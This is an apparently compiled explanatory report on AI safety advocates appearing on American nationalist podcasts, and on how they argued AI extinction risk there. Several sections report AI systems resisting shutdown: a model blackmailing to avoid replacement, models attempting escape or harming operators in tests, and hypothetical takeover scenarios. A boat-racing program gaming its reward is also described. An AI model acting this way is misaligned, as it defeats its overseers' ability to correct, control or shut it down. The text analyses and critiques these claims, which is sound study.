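# AI safety researchers and advocates as guests on nationalist podcasts and broadcasts

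## What are these shows, and what do AI safety guests warn about?

Since 2023, some researchers and campaigners who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or displace humanity have taken that warning to talk shows of the American populist right. The populist right is the nationalist wing of American conservatism, hostile to large corporations, immigration and international institutions. They have appeared most often on *War Room*, a daily political show hosted from Washington by Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. Most of the guests come from AI safety, a small field centred in London and around San Francisco, where there are few Trump voters.

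### War Room and its audience

Bannon worked in the White House from January to August 2017 and started *War Room* in October 2019. Inskeep (2025), in *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*, reported that the show runs 22 hours a week, with four hours every weekday and two on Saturday. It is available as a podcast and on Real America's Voice, a right-wing streaming, cable and satellite channel. Inskeep, who interviewed Bannon for NPR three days before Trump's second inauguration, noted two running themes, the 2020 election and a populist economics of lower taxes for the working class and higher taxes for the wealthy. Bannon and a guest that week both insisted the election was stolen, though each doubted the other's theory of how.

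The size of the show's audience is hard to establish, though podcast charts regularly place the show among the ten most popular political podcasts in the United States. Pod Engine's *Bannon's War Room*, an entry in a podcast database, lists 16,146 Apple Podcasts ratings as of October 2026 but no listener count, and only a fraction of listeners leave ratings. The survey firm SSRS (2026) compared the weekly audiences of leading conservative podcasts between late 2024 and spring 2026, but its commentary has no figure for *War Room*.

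Bannon's standing with Trump's supporters is clearer than his standing with Trump. He wants viewers to act, and in the NPR interview, which was edited for length and clarity, he spoke of people taking part in local party precincts and calling their congressman. In late 2024, when Bannon had just served four months in prison for defying a congressional subpoena, UnHerd judged that Trump had not meaningfully engaged with him since 2020. When Inskeep asked him a few months later whether he talked much to Trump, Bannon said, "Enough. And he watches the show," though this is only his own account. In May 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the podcast as influential and Bannon as having warned Trump's movement about AI and jobs for more than a year.

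Bannon is a Trump loyalist who contradicts the president on air over particular policies. The clearest example before AI was the H-1B visa, which lets companies hire skilled workers from abroad. Elon Musk wanted to keep it, Bannon wanted to end it, and Trump sided with Musk. Bannon told Inskeep that the owners of Silicon Valley do not believe in self-government, and he called their outlook "techno-feudalism", a term he has since applied to AI. Part of his case against the AI companies therefore comes from an older dispute about wages, foreign labour and concentrated wealth, and would hold even if AI never escaped human control.

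### Joe Allen

Joe Allen made AI a regular subject on *War Room*. He was a concert rigger, hanging lights and sound equipment for touring acts, until the pandemic emptied the venues. According to Gold's *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular*, he then drove around the country writing about the dangers of technology for outlets such as *The Federalist*. He was living in a van in 2021 when Bannon's producer called to invite him on the show, and Bannon offered him a job soon after. Allen has a master's degree from Boston University, where he studied religion and science.

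His title was "transhumanism editor". Transhumanism is the belief that technology should take people beyond their biological limits. Allen's book against it, *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*, came out in 2023 with a foreword by Bannon. Allen uses the word broadly. The library service Hoopla's description of the book quotes a passage that defines transhumanism as "the great merger of humankind with the Machine" and counts billions of smartphone users as its present stage. AI became Allen's main focus while he was at *War Room*, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

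Bannon encouraged Allen to travel with his message, and told Gold that Allen's theology, Southern manner and ease with a crowd suited working-class audiences. In March 2026 Allen addressed several hundred people at First Baptist Church in Dallas, a megachurch whose pastor is a longtime ally of Trump. He told them that the "tech elite" wanted to replace God with a "religion of AI". One of his slides showed the faces of AI executives on the tentacles of a Shoggoth, a monster from a 1936 story by H. P. Lovecraft. People who work on AI had already adopted the creature as a joking symbol of how little anyone understands about what happens inside the models.

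Allen had by then left the staff of *War Room*. Spitfire News, citing *TIME*, reported that he left after five years to help start Humans First, a group that campaigns against AI companies. His view of the remedy has also changed. In January, Mitchell (2026), in *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, reported that he wanted the states to "throw sand in the gears" but doubted that politics could solve the problem. He thought the outcome would depend on what the public was willing to accept. By September he was telling an audience in Dallas that the only solution was intervention by "big daddy gummint", according to Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*.

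### What the guests warn about

Allen's fear partly overlaps with that of the AI safety researchers. He worries that people will merge with machines or come to worship them, while the researchers worry about a machine that nobody can control. Some of the researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, the field's best-known pessimist, have called themselves transhumanists.

Their argument concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that would far exceed the best humans at every mental task. The danger they see is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. In a small, harmless case from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to win races, but the training rewarded points, which the game awarded for hitting targets along the course. The program ended up circling a lagoon and hitting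 the same targets each time they reappeared. It outscored human players without ever finishing the race.

A boat going in circles hurts nobody, and an engineer can switch it off. The researchers ask what would happen if the same kind of mismatch occurred in a system that plans better than its makers. Being shut down would interfere with almost any goal, so such a system would have a reason to prevent it and might succeed.

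Extinction risk is the chance that AI ends the human species. People in the field often ask one another for a "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom", which is a personal estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. These estimates are hard to compare because one speaker may mean the death of everyone and another a permanent loss of human control, and many don't specify a time period. The term has spread despite this. *The MAGA Case Against AI Accelerationism* (Wright, 2025) lists "Joe's (p)doom" among the topics of the journalist Robert Wright's August 2025 interview with Allen.

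Much of the money behind this work comes from donors in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Three organisations recur among the guests and their backers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, is the oldest and most pessimistic of them. Its leaders, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, stated their view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco combines research with lobbying. In 2023 it published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of scientists and company heads, that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute, led by the physicist Max Tegmark, called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In January 2026 it gathered about 90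 church leaders, trade unionists, progressives and Trump supporters in a New Orleans hotel. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a press report reposted by the Institute for Family Studies, describes the meeting.

For years such groups had focused on elite institutions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging these institutions to take the risk seriously, and that the money created a supply of trained people for AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Ordinary people were harder to reach. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, told the newspaper that people in its research ranked existential risk last among their worries about AI, behind lost jobs and damage to human relationships.

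### The split on the right

Trump's return to office in 2025 brought two groups with opposite views of AI, the populists and the tech right, into one coalition. The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials allied with Trump who want AI built fast with few rules. Others often call them accelerationists. The usual examples are David Sacks, who was Trump's "AI czar" until 2026, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

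The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* gives the fullest account of the dispute. The skeptics are mostly religious and populist conservatives such as Senator Josh Hawley. They fear for jobs, children and local communities, and many of them remember what globalisation did to factory towns. The techno-optimists expect cures for disease and rapid growth, and they argue that any restraint could let China dominate the century. The largest group, which includes most elected Republicans, is between the two. These politicians habitually favour business, hold few firm views on AI and usually side with the optimists, though they will make minor concessions, such as asking data centres to pay more for their electricity.

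Mitchell divides the field differently, with populist, pro-family and national-security coalitions all opposed to the accelerationists. One of her sources, Tim Estes, who founded a company that uses AI to make the internet safer for children, claimed that those three represent at least 80 percent of Trump's base, but he cited no poll. In both accounts, the accelerationists are few but powerful. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which angered Hawley and Florida Governor Ron DeSantis. Andreessen's firm had already backed a $100 million political fund that campaigns against strict AI rules. Bannon conceded to Mitchell that on paper the accelerationists were by far the strongest coalition. In May 2026 Axios reported that the prevailing view inside the White House was still that America would win the AI race by keeping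 regulation light.

The accelerationists' best argument with a nationalist audience is that the United States must beat China. The populists' answer, as Hawley told Mitchell, is that if beating China matters so much, the United States should restrict China's access to American technology. Yet Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, want American firms to be able to sell advanced chips to Chinese customers. Some conservatives who are friendly to AI also oppose these sales, but the issue lets Bannon present the tech right as less patriotic than its slogans suggest.

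In September 2026, Allen debated Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist and co-founder of the data company Palantir, on stage in Dallas. Lonsdale presented AI as the latest in a line of American technologies that included railways and aircraft, and suggested that Chinese "psyops" were driving the complaints about it. Allen called data centres an incubator for "algorithmic immigrants" and said that billionaires were making decisions for people like him without consulting them. Smith thought Allen dominated the debate, and saw it as a sign of how well the language of Trump's movement was adapting to a campaign against AI companies.

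This split gave outside critics of the companies a way in. The American Conservative judged the skeptics' proposals sometimes vague, especially on jobs, where the obvious remedies embarrass Republicans, and said the skeptics lacked a coherent positive vision. The skeptics had a grievance and an opponent, and AI safety advocates could supply technical knowledge and the unsettling report that the people building these systems do not fully understand them. The advocates faced an administration disinclined to regulate, and the populist shows reached voters that administration needed. The Philadelphia Inquirer described the surge of populist and bipartisan discontent with AI companies as a new opportunity for the advocates. The two groups were allied against particular companies before they agreed about extinction, which few listeners ranked high among their worries, if the Seismic Foundation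 is right.

### What counts as an appearance

An AI safety guest is someone who works or campaigns to prevent catastrophe from AI and does not work for a company that builds it. A guest appears on a programme by speaking on it, live or in a recorded interview. Clips from elsewhere and the host's discussion of a guest's book do not count as appearances. Speeches at the National Conservatism conference, an annual meeting of nationalist politicians, writers and activists, reach a similar audience and show how advocates adapt their case, but no host questions the speaker.

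The definition excludes company executives, even those who talk about extinction, because they have products to sell and a direct stake in the rules. It includes former employees who now warn about the work. Allen was part of the show while he was an editor, but he counts as a guest advocate for his later return to *War Room*, when Spitfire News reported that he was promoting a Humans First tour.

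*War Room* is the core case because it joins a nationalist programme, a daily schedule and an audience that its host tries to mobilise. Four other outlets come close:

- *The Tucker Carlson Show*, which Carlson launched in 2024 after Fox News dismissed him, shares much of the nationalism. It is a weekly programme of long interviews, so a guest has time to lay out a whole argument.
- *The Megyn Kelly Show* belongs to another former Fox presenter and is closer to a general news and legal programme with a conservative audience. Its weekly audience grew by 115 percent between late 2024 and spring 2026, against 13 percent for Carlson's, according to SSRS. These are rates of growth and do not show which show is larger.
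- *The American Conservative* is a magazine. Its writers can quote skeptics and optimists side by side, and an article leaves a fixed text.
- American Compass is a think tank that argues for tariffs, stronger unions and support for families. It addresses legislators and their staff far more than a mass audience.

Surviving records of the broadcasts vary in completeness and reliability. Pod Engine has transcripts for 2,948 of the 4,667 *War Room* episodes it lists. Software produces most podcast transcripts, and it gets names wrong and mixes up speakers. Video preserves tone and interruptions. Press reports include only what the reporter chose to quote, and an episode title may show that a guest appeared but not what anyone said.

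## Who has appeared, where, and how were they invited?

The first AI safety interview on these shows that can be closely dated is from June 2025, about two years after the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on extinction. Several more followed within about five months. Four events in that period gave hosts a reason to cover the subject: a fight in Congress over state AI laws, the 2025 National Conservatism conference (NatCon), the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a petition against superintelligence.

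The table covers 2023 to late 2026. "Unconfirmed" means that no reliable record settles the point.

| Date | Guest | Affiliation | Show | Length | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After July 2023, exact date unconfirmed | Dan Hendrycks | Center for AI Safety; adviser to xAI | *The Glenn Beck Podcast*, episode 224 | Unconfirmed | Host's written description |
| Some months before June 2025 | Tristan Harris | Center for Humane Technology | Glenn Beck's programme | Unconfirmed | Harris's recollection on air |
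| Late June 2025 | Tristan Harris | Center for Humane Technology | Glenn Beck's radio show | About 15 minutes, estimated | Rush transcript |
| By early September 2025 | Nate Soares | MIRI | Interview with Joe Allen of *War Room* | Unconfirmed | Mention by Geoffrey Miller |
| 2–4 September 2025 | Geoffrey Miller | University of New Mexico | Interview with Joe Allen at NatCon | Short | Recording |
| 19 September 2025 | Geoffrey Miller | University of New Mexico | *War Room: Battleground* | 48 minutes | Video |
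| 22 October 2025 | Max Tegmark (guest or clip unconfirmed) | Future of Life Institute; MIT | *War Room*, episode 4870 | Unconfirmed | Machine transcript |
| Between 22 October and December 2025 | Max Tegmark | Future of Life Institute; MIT | Glenn Beck's radio show | Unconfirmed | Rush transcript and written summary |
| April 2026 | Joe Allen (may only have been mentioned) | Humans First | *War Room*, episode 5289 | Unconfirmed | Machine summary |
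| 29 April 2026 | Tristan Harris | Center for Humane Technology | *The Megyn Kelly Show*, episode 1306 | Part of an episode | Machine summary |
| Unconfirmed | Liron Shapira | Host of *Doom Debates* | *War Room: Battleground*, episode 922 | Unconfirmed | Episode number only |
| Unconfirmed | Nate Soares | MIRI | *TAC Right Now* (*The American Conservative*) | Unconfirmed | Programme description |
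| Unconfirmed | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | MIRI | American Compass podcast | Unconfirmed | Mention only |
| Unconfirmed | Nate Soares | MIRI | *Americano* (*The Spectator*) | 42 minutes | Programme description |
| Unconfirmed | Max Tegmark | Future of Life Institute; MIT | *Americano* (*The Spectator*) | 28 minutes | Programme description |

### War Room

Miller's interview of 19 September 2025 is the best documented of the *War Room* entries. Miller, a psychology professor who campaigns against the AI industry, spoke for 48 minutes on *Battleground*, the show's evening edition. The video survives, so anyone can check the questions and his answers.

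There is much less evidence about Soares's appearance. Just after NatCon, Miller wrote that Allen had recently interviewed Soares about extinction risk. The interview therefore took place by early September, but Miller didn't give its exact date or length.

Shapira's appearance has an episode number but no confirmed date. He is not from one of the large safety organisations. In *Living with a 50% P(Doom)*, an interview whose transcript Shapira posted, another podcaster introduced him as a technology entrepreneur and the host of *Doom Debates*.

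Tegmark is the hardest case to confirm. Software labelled one of the voices in episode 4870 as his. The episode aired on the day his institute released its petition, which Bannon signed, so an interview is plausible. But a clip of Tegmark speaking elsewhere would get the same label, and shows often play clips of a campaign on the day it starts. Without the video, the entry remains doubtful.

Such labels can be badly wrong. StationLM's *Episode 5289*, another automated record, summarizes a *War Room* broadcast from April 2026 and lists people with a line on what each was doing. The list includes the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, who were evidently in the news that day rather than guests on the show. It also describes "Michael Dell" as running for governor of Minnesota and selling discounted pillows, almost certainly a mistake for Mike Lindell, the founder of MyPillow.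 Allen is listed as co-leader of an AI group with "Amy Kramer", a misspelling of Amy Kremer. He may well have been a guest, since he returned to the show after leaving its staff, but his name on this list does not prove it.

No interview with an AI safety researcher on *War Room* in 2023 or 2024 is confirmed. Allen was on the show's staff throughout both years and covered the subject himself.

### Glenn Beck

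Four of the fifteen entries are for Glenn Beck, a former Fox News presenter who founded the conservative company Blaze Media. Beck is closer to small-government conservatism than to Bannon's economic nationalism. He has a daily radio programme and a separate podcast of longer interviews. His website posts transcripts of some radio segments, so his guests are easier to quote than Bannon's.

Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, may have been the first of them. The Glenn Beck Podcast's episode description, *Elon Musk Adviser*, is undated but mentions his role at xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk announced in July 2023. That role makes him a borderline case, because an AI safety guest is supposed to be independent of the AI companies. Hendrycks took a token salary of one dollar from xAI and no shares, but Beck's headline still introduced him by his link to Musk, whom many more of Beck's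 listeners would have known.

Harris is a former design ethicist at Google who became known for criticising social media. Glenn Beck's *Is AI now UNCONTROLLABLE?* has no date either, but Harris's remarks place it within a period of about ten days. He described a test, which he said was a few days old, in which an AI model used blackmail in 96 percent of cases when told it would be replaced. Anthropic published that result on 20 June 2025. He also argued against a ten-year block on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from Trump's budget bill on 1 July. The transcript has roughly 2,500 words, about 15 minutes of talk, with a commercial break in the middle. When Beck asked what an ordinary person should do, he told Harris that they had about 90 seconds left.

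According to Beck's site, these transcripts are rushed and may contain errors. The transcript of the Harris interview has "HAI" where Beck almost certainly said "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and "(inaudible)" in place of a Harvard biologist's name. The transcripts are good enough to establish what a guest argued, but a quotation whose meaning depends on a single word needs checking against the audio.

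There are two records of Tegmark's visit: another rush transcript, for Glenn Beck's *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*, and a summary from Beck's own company, Blaze Media's *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity* (2025). They discussed a petition that came out on 22 October 2025, so the interview took place between that day and the end of the year.

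### Other shows, and the gaps

StationLM lists Harris's appearance on *The Megyn Kelly Show* under 29 April 2026. The episode's first subject was threats of violence against Trump, and the other guest was the historian Victor Davis Hanson. It is less clear what Harris said, because what appears to be StationLM's summary of the episode combines the two conversations in one list that doesn't show who made each point.

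Harrison Berger and Joseph Addington, two staff members at *The American Conservative*, interviewed Soares. The magazine's *TAC Right Now* describes his book as new, which suggests the interview took place in autumn 2025. Soares and Yudkowsky also appeared together on American Compass's podcast. Yudkowsky is the better known of the two, but this is his only listed appearance, while Soares has four.

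The British evidence comes only from *The Spectator*, a conservative magazine that is not especially nationalist. Freddy Gray, who hosts its podcast on American politics, *Americano*, spoke with Soares for 42 minutes (*Superintelligence*) and with Tegmark for 28 (*Is AI satanic?*). GB News, the British channel closest in style to the American shows, has no confirmed appearances, but some may be missing because its many short studio interviews leave little trace in podcast catalogues.

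No AI safety researcher or advocate is confirmed to have appeared on Tucker Carlson's show. His viewers have heard about the danger of AI from company heads instead. Elon Musk, who was setting up his own AI company at the time, told Carlson in April 2023, when the show was still on Fox, that AI could destroy civilisation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave Carlson a long interview in September 2025.

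### How the bookings came about

For most of these interviews, nobody has said publicly who made the first approach. The circumstances point to several different routes.

AI safety guests usually came to *War Room* through Allen. He interviewed Soares and did the first interview with Miller, and as the editor responsible for the subject he probably chose them too. His August interview with Robert Wright suggests that he was already looking beyond the populist right by then. A researcher who wanted to reach Bannon's audience therefore had one obvious contact, who already knew the vocabulary of AI safety.

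Miller met Allen at NatCon. He gave a 15-minute talk there in early September 2025, on a panel called "AI and the American Soul". According to a press report quoted in *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, someone handed Miller a microphone a few hours later, and he berated Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, who had just given a speech praising technology founders. Miller told him that the industry shared "virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism".

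Miller says he received a good deal of interest from conservative media after his talk, including the short interview with Allen. The 48-minute interview followed about two weeks later, and he treated it as a chance to try out new arguments and metaphors. The timing suggests that the conference led to the longer interview, though nobody has confirmed it.

Soares and Yudkowsky had a book to promote, published on 16 September 2025, and *The American Conservative* gave it as the reason for talking to Soares. His interview with Allen took place shortly before publication, when publishers normally arrange interviews, so it was probably part of the same campaign. The campaign was also aimed at audiences beyond the right. One of the two spoke to Hank Green, a popular science presenter on YouTube who has also interviewed Senator Bernie Sanders about AI.

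Glenn Beck had already signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* when Tegmark came on his show with the petition, so Tegmark had little need to win him over. Beck said on air that he had long admired Tegmark's work and, according to Blaze Media, urged listeners to add their names. The Future of Life Institute reported almost 65,000 signatures in the newsletter that followed the statement's launch. The signatories included eight Nobel laureates and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the institute listed Beck and Bannon among the political and media figures who had signed.

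Harris had known Glenn Beck far longer, and reminded him that they had met in about 2017, when both were worried about social media. Harris had built the relationship on a shared concern about harm to children, years before he warned Beck's audience about uncontrollable AI. A few months before the June interview, he had been on the programme to discuss a chatbot companion and a child's suicide. At the end of the June interview, Beck asked a researcher in the studio to get Harris's proposals, which the website then posted as "five steps" for listeners to use when calling Congress.

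### The Alliance for Secure AI

Some advocates have made reaching conservatives their job. Brendan Steinhauser is a Republican strategist from Texas who organised for the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009, and later managed one of John Cornyn's Senate campaigns. He now leads the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit founded in 2025 to warn the public about advanced AI. He has spent his career talking to Republican audiences and knows many of the people who decide what those audiences hear.

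By May 2026 he was working alongside Bannon. Axios reported that they and Kremer were among more than 60 Trump allies who signed a letter asking the president to have powerful AI models vetted before release.

Steinhauser has no entry in the table because no dated interview with him is confirmed, though he has very likely given several. None of the bookings in the table can be traced to the Alliance. So far, the Alliance is important for the contacts it maintains between AI safety and conservative politics, which are harder to document than a broadcast.

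### Paid outreach through influencers

AI safety groups have also been paying for attention, mostly on other platforms. The Philadelphia Inquirer's April 2026 article *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a change of strategy after a decade of spending on elite institutions. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the research group Palisade, explained the change at an event in Berkeley. He had concluded there was now plenty of research on how AI might escape human control, but too few people who could explain it to the public.

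The event marked the end of the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for about a dozen experienced video makers. One had made videos about romance novels, and others had campaigned on climate change. The fellowship required them to devote 60 percent of their output during those weeks to AI's effects on society, which could include either job losses or catastrophe.

ControlAI, a British non-profit, pays established presenters directly because they reach far more people than its own YouTube channel does. The channel's videos in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of Green's *SciShow* drew 1.8 million. Many of those *SciShow* viewers would have watched anyway, and view counts don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Green told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would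 kill everyone.

The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects since 2025. Its application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. The earlier effort to persuade elites was much larger, costing at least $20 million a year on average. ControlAI's spending would add to the institute's budget, but the newspaper gives no total.

Paying for reach also creates pressures. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told the Berkeley audience about one that had flopped at first. It was about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", relying on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to reach 10 million views. Merve Hickok heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a group concerned with fairness and civil rights. She told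 the newspaper that money on both sides had polarised the field and drawn attention away from harms to people's rights.

The recipients named in the article are science educators and people who already make videos about AI. None is a nationalist host, and there is no evidence that any group paid for a guest to appear on *War Room* or Beck's show. The institute counts both hosts as allies. Its head of communications, Ben Cumming, told the newspaper that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Beck, Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader were fighting for the same thing. All four had recently endorsed a declaration calling for humans to stay in charge of AI and for its makers to be accountable. The newspaper noted that such allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

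## How did guests explain the extinction argument on these shows?

Nate Soares took the standard extinction argument to more of these shows than any other guest. His tour for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* included a live booking on *War Room* in the week of publication, separate from his earlier interview with Joe Allen. On 20 September 2025 MIRI (2025) announced on social media that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had appeared on CNN, ABC News Live and *War Room* within a couple of days. Bannon introduced "the authors", which suggests that both men appeared, and called their work "a landmark book everyone should get and read". A video of the interview exists, but MIRI's posts quote only Bannon's praise, so they don't show what the two men told his viewers.

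The fullest text of Soares's case from that month is the transcript of an episode of *The World Unpacked*, a foreign policy podcast. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, interviewed Soares and mentioned in passing that he had recently been on Bannon's show. *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025) covers the whole argument, from how companies build AI to what governments should do about it, and includes Bateman's objections. The transcript is machine-generated and garbles some words, but the reasoning is easy to follow.

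Liron Shapira makes much the same argument with less certainty. Outside *War Room*, he has put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent. His *War Room* episode had probably aired by mid-January 2026, when a podcast directory listed an episode numbered four higher. No transcript confirms which routes to an AI takeover he called most likely, or how soon he expected one. Max Tegmark's appearance on *War Room* is still unconfirmed, so the evidence for his involvement is the petition he took to Glenn Beck.

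### What the companies are trying to build

Soares told Bateman that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI set out to build machines that exceed people at all mental tasks, and developed chatbots along the way. Bateman raised the possibility that such talk is publicity for investors. Soares answered that MIRI is older than many of these companies and that its staff had talked to some of the founders before they started the companies, often giving advice that the founders ignored. He added that DeepMind had built a champion Go program and worked on protein folding, neither of which involves chat.

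That is a fair answer about what the companies intend, but it doesn't show whether they will succeed. On that question, Soares relied on the trend, saying that machines could not hold a conversation five years earlier.

Soares wouldn't give a date for superintelligence. He said someone watching early primates pick up tools would have had trouble predicting when one lineage would build a civilisation, since a chimpanzee's brain is very close to a human's. AI might have similar thresholds, he said, such as when AI systems can do AI research themselves. He admitted that nobody knows how near these thresholds are, "if they're there at all". He thought superintelligence could arrive that same year or take ten years, but probably wouldn't take twenty.

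Such a loose forecast is hard to test, but he suggested that doubtful listeners watch for AI systems that keep working on difficult tasks for long periods on their own initiative. He expected AI agents to "fumble around for a while" first. Agents have since become much better at such work.

### How training could produce goals nobody asked for

Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, was ordinary software. Engineers wrote its instructions and knew what each line did. A modern AI model starts as an enormous set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Companies feed in data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly after each piece to bring the output closer to whatever the training rewards. The engineers understand this procedure, but they don't understand the numbers it produces.

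Soares compared this to breeding animals. A breeder who knows everything about the pens and the matings but can't read DNA can't be sure what kind of animal will result. He used the same idea that week on a podcast from within the AI safety field, the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), and the phrase for it in the summary is "grown not crafted".

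The comparison with animal breeding might not frighten a listener who keeps dogs. People turned wolves into pets thousands of years before anyone had heard of genetics, and most dogs are safe around children. The comparison is alarming only if the animal will one day be much cleverer than the breeder, and that claim needs a separate defence.

Researchers can now find some concepts inside a model and even use them to steer it. In the podcast interview *EP 327*, Rutt and Soares discussed a 2024 experiment involving the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers at Anthropic had found a pattern of activity inside one of the company's models that corresponded to the bridge. When they strengthened that pattern, the model brought the bridge into answers about almost anything.

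Finding a goal in a model is harder than finding a pattern that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. People can check for that pattern because they know what the bridge is, but nobody knows what an unintended goal would look like among billions of numbers, or whether it would be in one place. Rutt and Soares also discussed whether understanding of models might improve enough to prevent a catastrophe. If it did, this step of the argument would fail, so the claim must be limited to saying that nobody can read a model's goals yet.

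Soares told Bateman about laboratory tests as evidence that training does produce unwanted goals. He said AI systems had tried to escape from the lab. Researchers had also fooled some into thinking they could kill their operators, and the systems had tried to do so. He cautioned that the models might have been playing a role. Because engineers grow these systems, he said, it is hard to tell whether they are role-playing or acting strategically.

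That caution is to his credit, but it weakens his best evidence. A model that has read thousands of stories about rogue computers may produce another when a test resembles the start of one, though a system that escapes because escaping seems to fit the story has still escaped.

His theoretical argument, which he discussed on the podcast Clearer Thinking, is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped humans only by how many descendants they left, but it made them want sweet food and sex rather than descendants above all else. Satisfying those desires led to descendants in the conditions of the time, but once people were clever enough, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Training might likewise leave a model with drives that match its makers' wishes only in the conditions of training.

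One weakness of the analogy is that nobody was in charge of evolution, while AI companies constantly watch their models and retrain them when they misbehave. This helps as long as the company can see the misbehaviour and still has the power to retrain the model. The rest of the argument is about what happens when either condition fails.

### Why there might be only one chance

Soares used "intelligence" to mean whatever separates people from mice, not what separates "the nerds from the jocks". He thought many people were wrong to worry mainly about someone giving an AI robot bodies or nuclear weapons, because humans started on the savanna with nothing and eventually made their own nuclear weapons. If a machine had that ability and could use it far faster than people can, Soares said, predicting how to fight it would be like someone in 1800 predicting how to fight a modern army.

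Bateman pointed out that when humans rose to power, no cleverer species was already watching them with a finger on "the big red button", whereas an AI would have to gain power under human supervision. Soares agreed that this improves people's chances, but not by much.

He argued that engineers can test a method for making AI safe on a weak model in a laboratory, and if it fails, they can learn from the failure and try again. But at some point they have to rely on the method with a system strong enough to escape, copy itself across the internet and take control of the world's resources. If the method fails then, they can't try again. Other sciences got through their early mistakes because those mistakes killed only a few people, he said, citing the alchemists who poisoned themselves with mercury. He thought humanity could solve the problem if it had three retries.

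This argument is weaker if the last safe test closely resembles the first dangerous use. If AI improves in small steps, each model is only a little stronger than one that engineers have already tested, and most of what they learned should carry over, but it might not if there are sudden thresholds. Soares had already said that he didn't know whether such thresholds exist. What he told Bateman therefore better supports the claim that the risk is serious than the flat prediction in his book's title.

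Bateman also asked why a runaway AI would be any worse than a drug cartel or a terrorist group, which governments can track and attack. Soares accepted that people might recover from some early escapes. He then recalled that people used to assure MIRI that nobody would ever let an AI on the internet, and that it would speak only to highly trained gatekeepers. MIRI's researchers spent years explaining why even gatekeepers might fail. Instead, he said, companies put their models online "the moment they possibly can".

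The story is a good one because it really happened, and it should worry anyone counting on careful management. But it is about companies, and we can learn little about superintelligence from it. A company might reasonably reply that the early chatbots were too weak to need gatekeepers, and that it would treat a dangerous system differently.

Soares said fairly little about how an AI would win. He suggested it might learn enough about the genome to design and make its own biological material. He also imagined people asking it for a cure for cancer and being unable to tell whether the cure did anything else. He described minds that think 10,000 times faster than a person and never sleep. In his view, the human brain shows how much AI could still improve, since a person runs on about 100 watts while training a model takes as much electricity as a small city.

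But thinking faster doesn't make cells in a dish grow faster, and a plan that depends on laboratories and factories leaves time for somebody to notice. Soares answered that there must be some level of ability beyond which "there's no coming back", even if nobody can say where it is. Shapira has been more specific about the off switch. He told one interviewer in 2025 that a superintelligent system would resist shutdown, hide its abilities and rewrite its own code. In another interview from that year, Doom Debates' *Liron Debunks The Most Common “AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments*, he spent more than half an hour answering objections.

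### Why people would die

Soares said that a powerful AI would compete with people for resources because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them. The AI in this argument does not hate anyone, just as builders who put up a skyscraper have nothing against the ants whose home they destroy. Bateman added that most of the harm people do to wildlife comes from taking over habitat. He recalled passages in the book where an AI uses up the oxygen in the atmosphere or builds so many factories that the planet overheats. Shapira also used the ant comparison, with a highway instead of a skyscraper.

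The comparison with builders and ants is probably the easiest part of the case to remember, and it corrects the idea, familiar from films, that the machine has to be evil. But it doesn't fully support the claim of extinction, because builders destroy only the nests in their way and plenty of ants survive. Soares's wording to Bateman was more cautious here than his book's title, since he spoke of an AI killing "large segments of humanity". To conclude that everyone would die, a listener also has to accept that the system would use so much of the planet that no part stayed habitable, and that it would place no value on leaving some people alive.

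### Why the guests want development to stop

Bateman told Soares that many researchers accept about half of this. They agree that superintelligence could threaten everyone, and they put the danger at 10 to 50 percent, but they are working on technical solutions and don't think the problem is hopeless. Soares thought those estimates were too low, but argued that even they were high enough to act on. He said that if a bridge in the middle of a city had a 25 percent chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it and build a better one, whatever the benefits of keeping it open.

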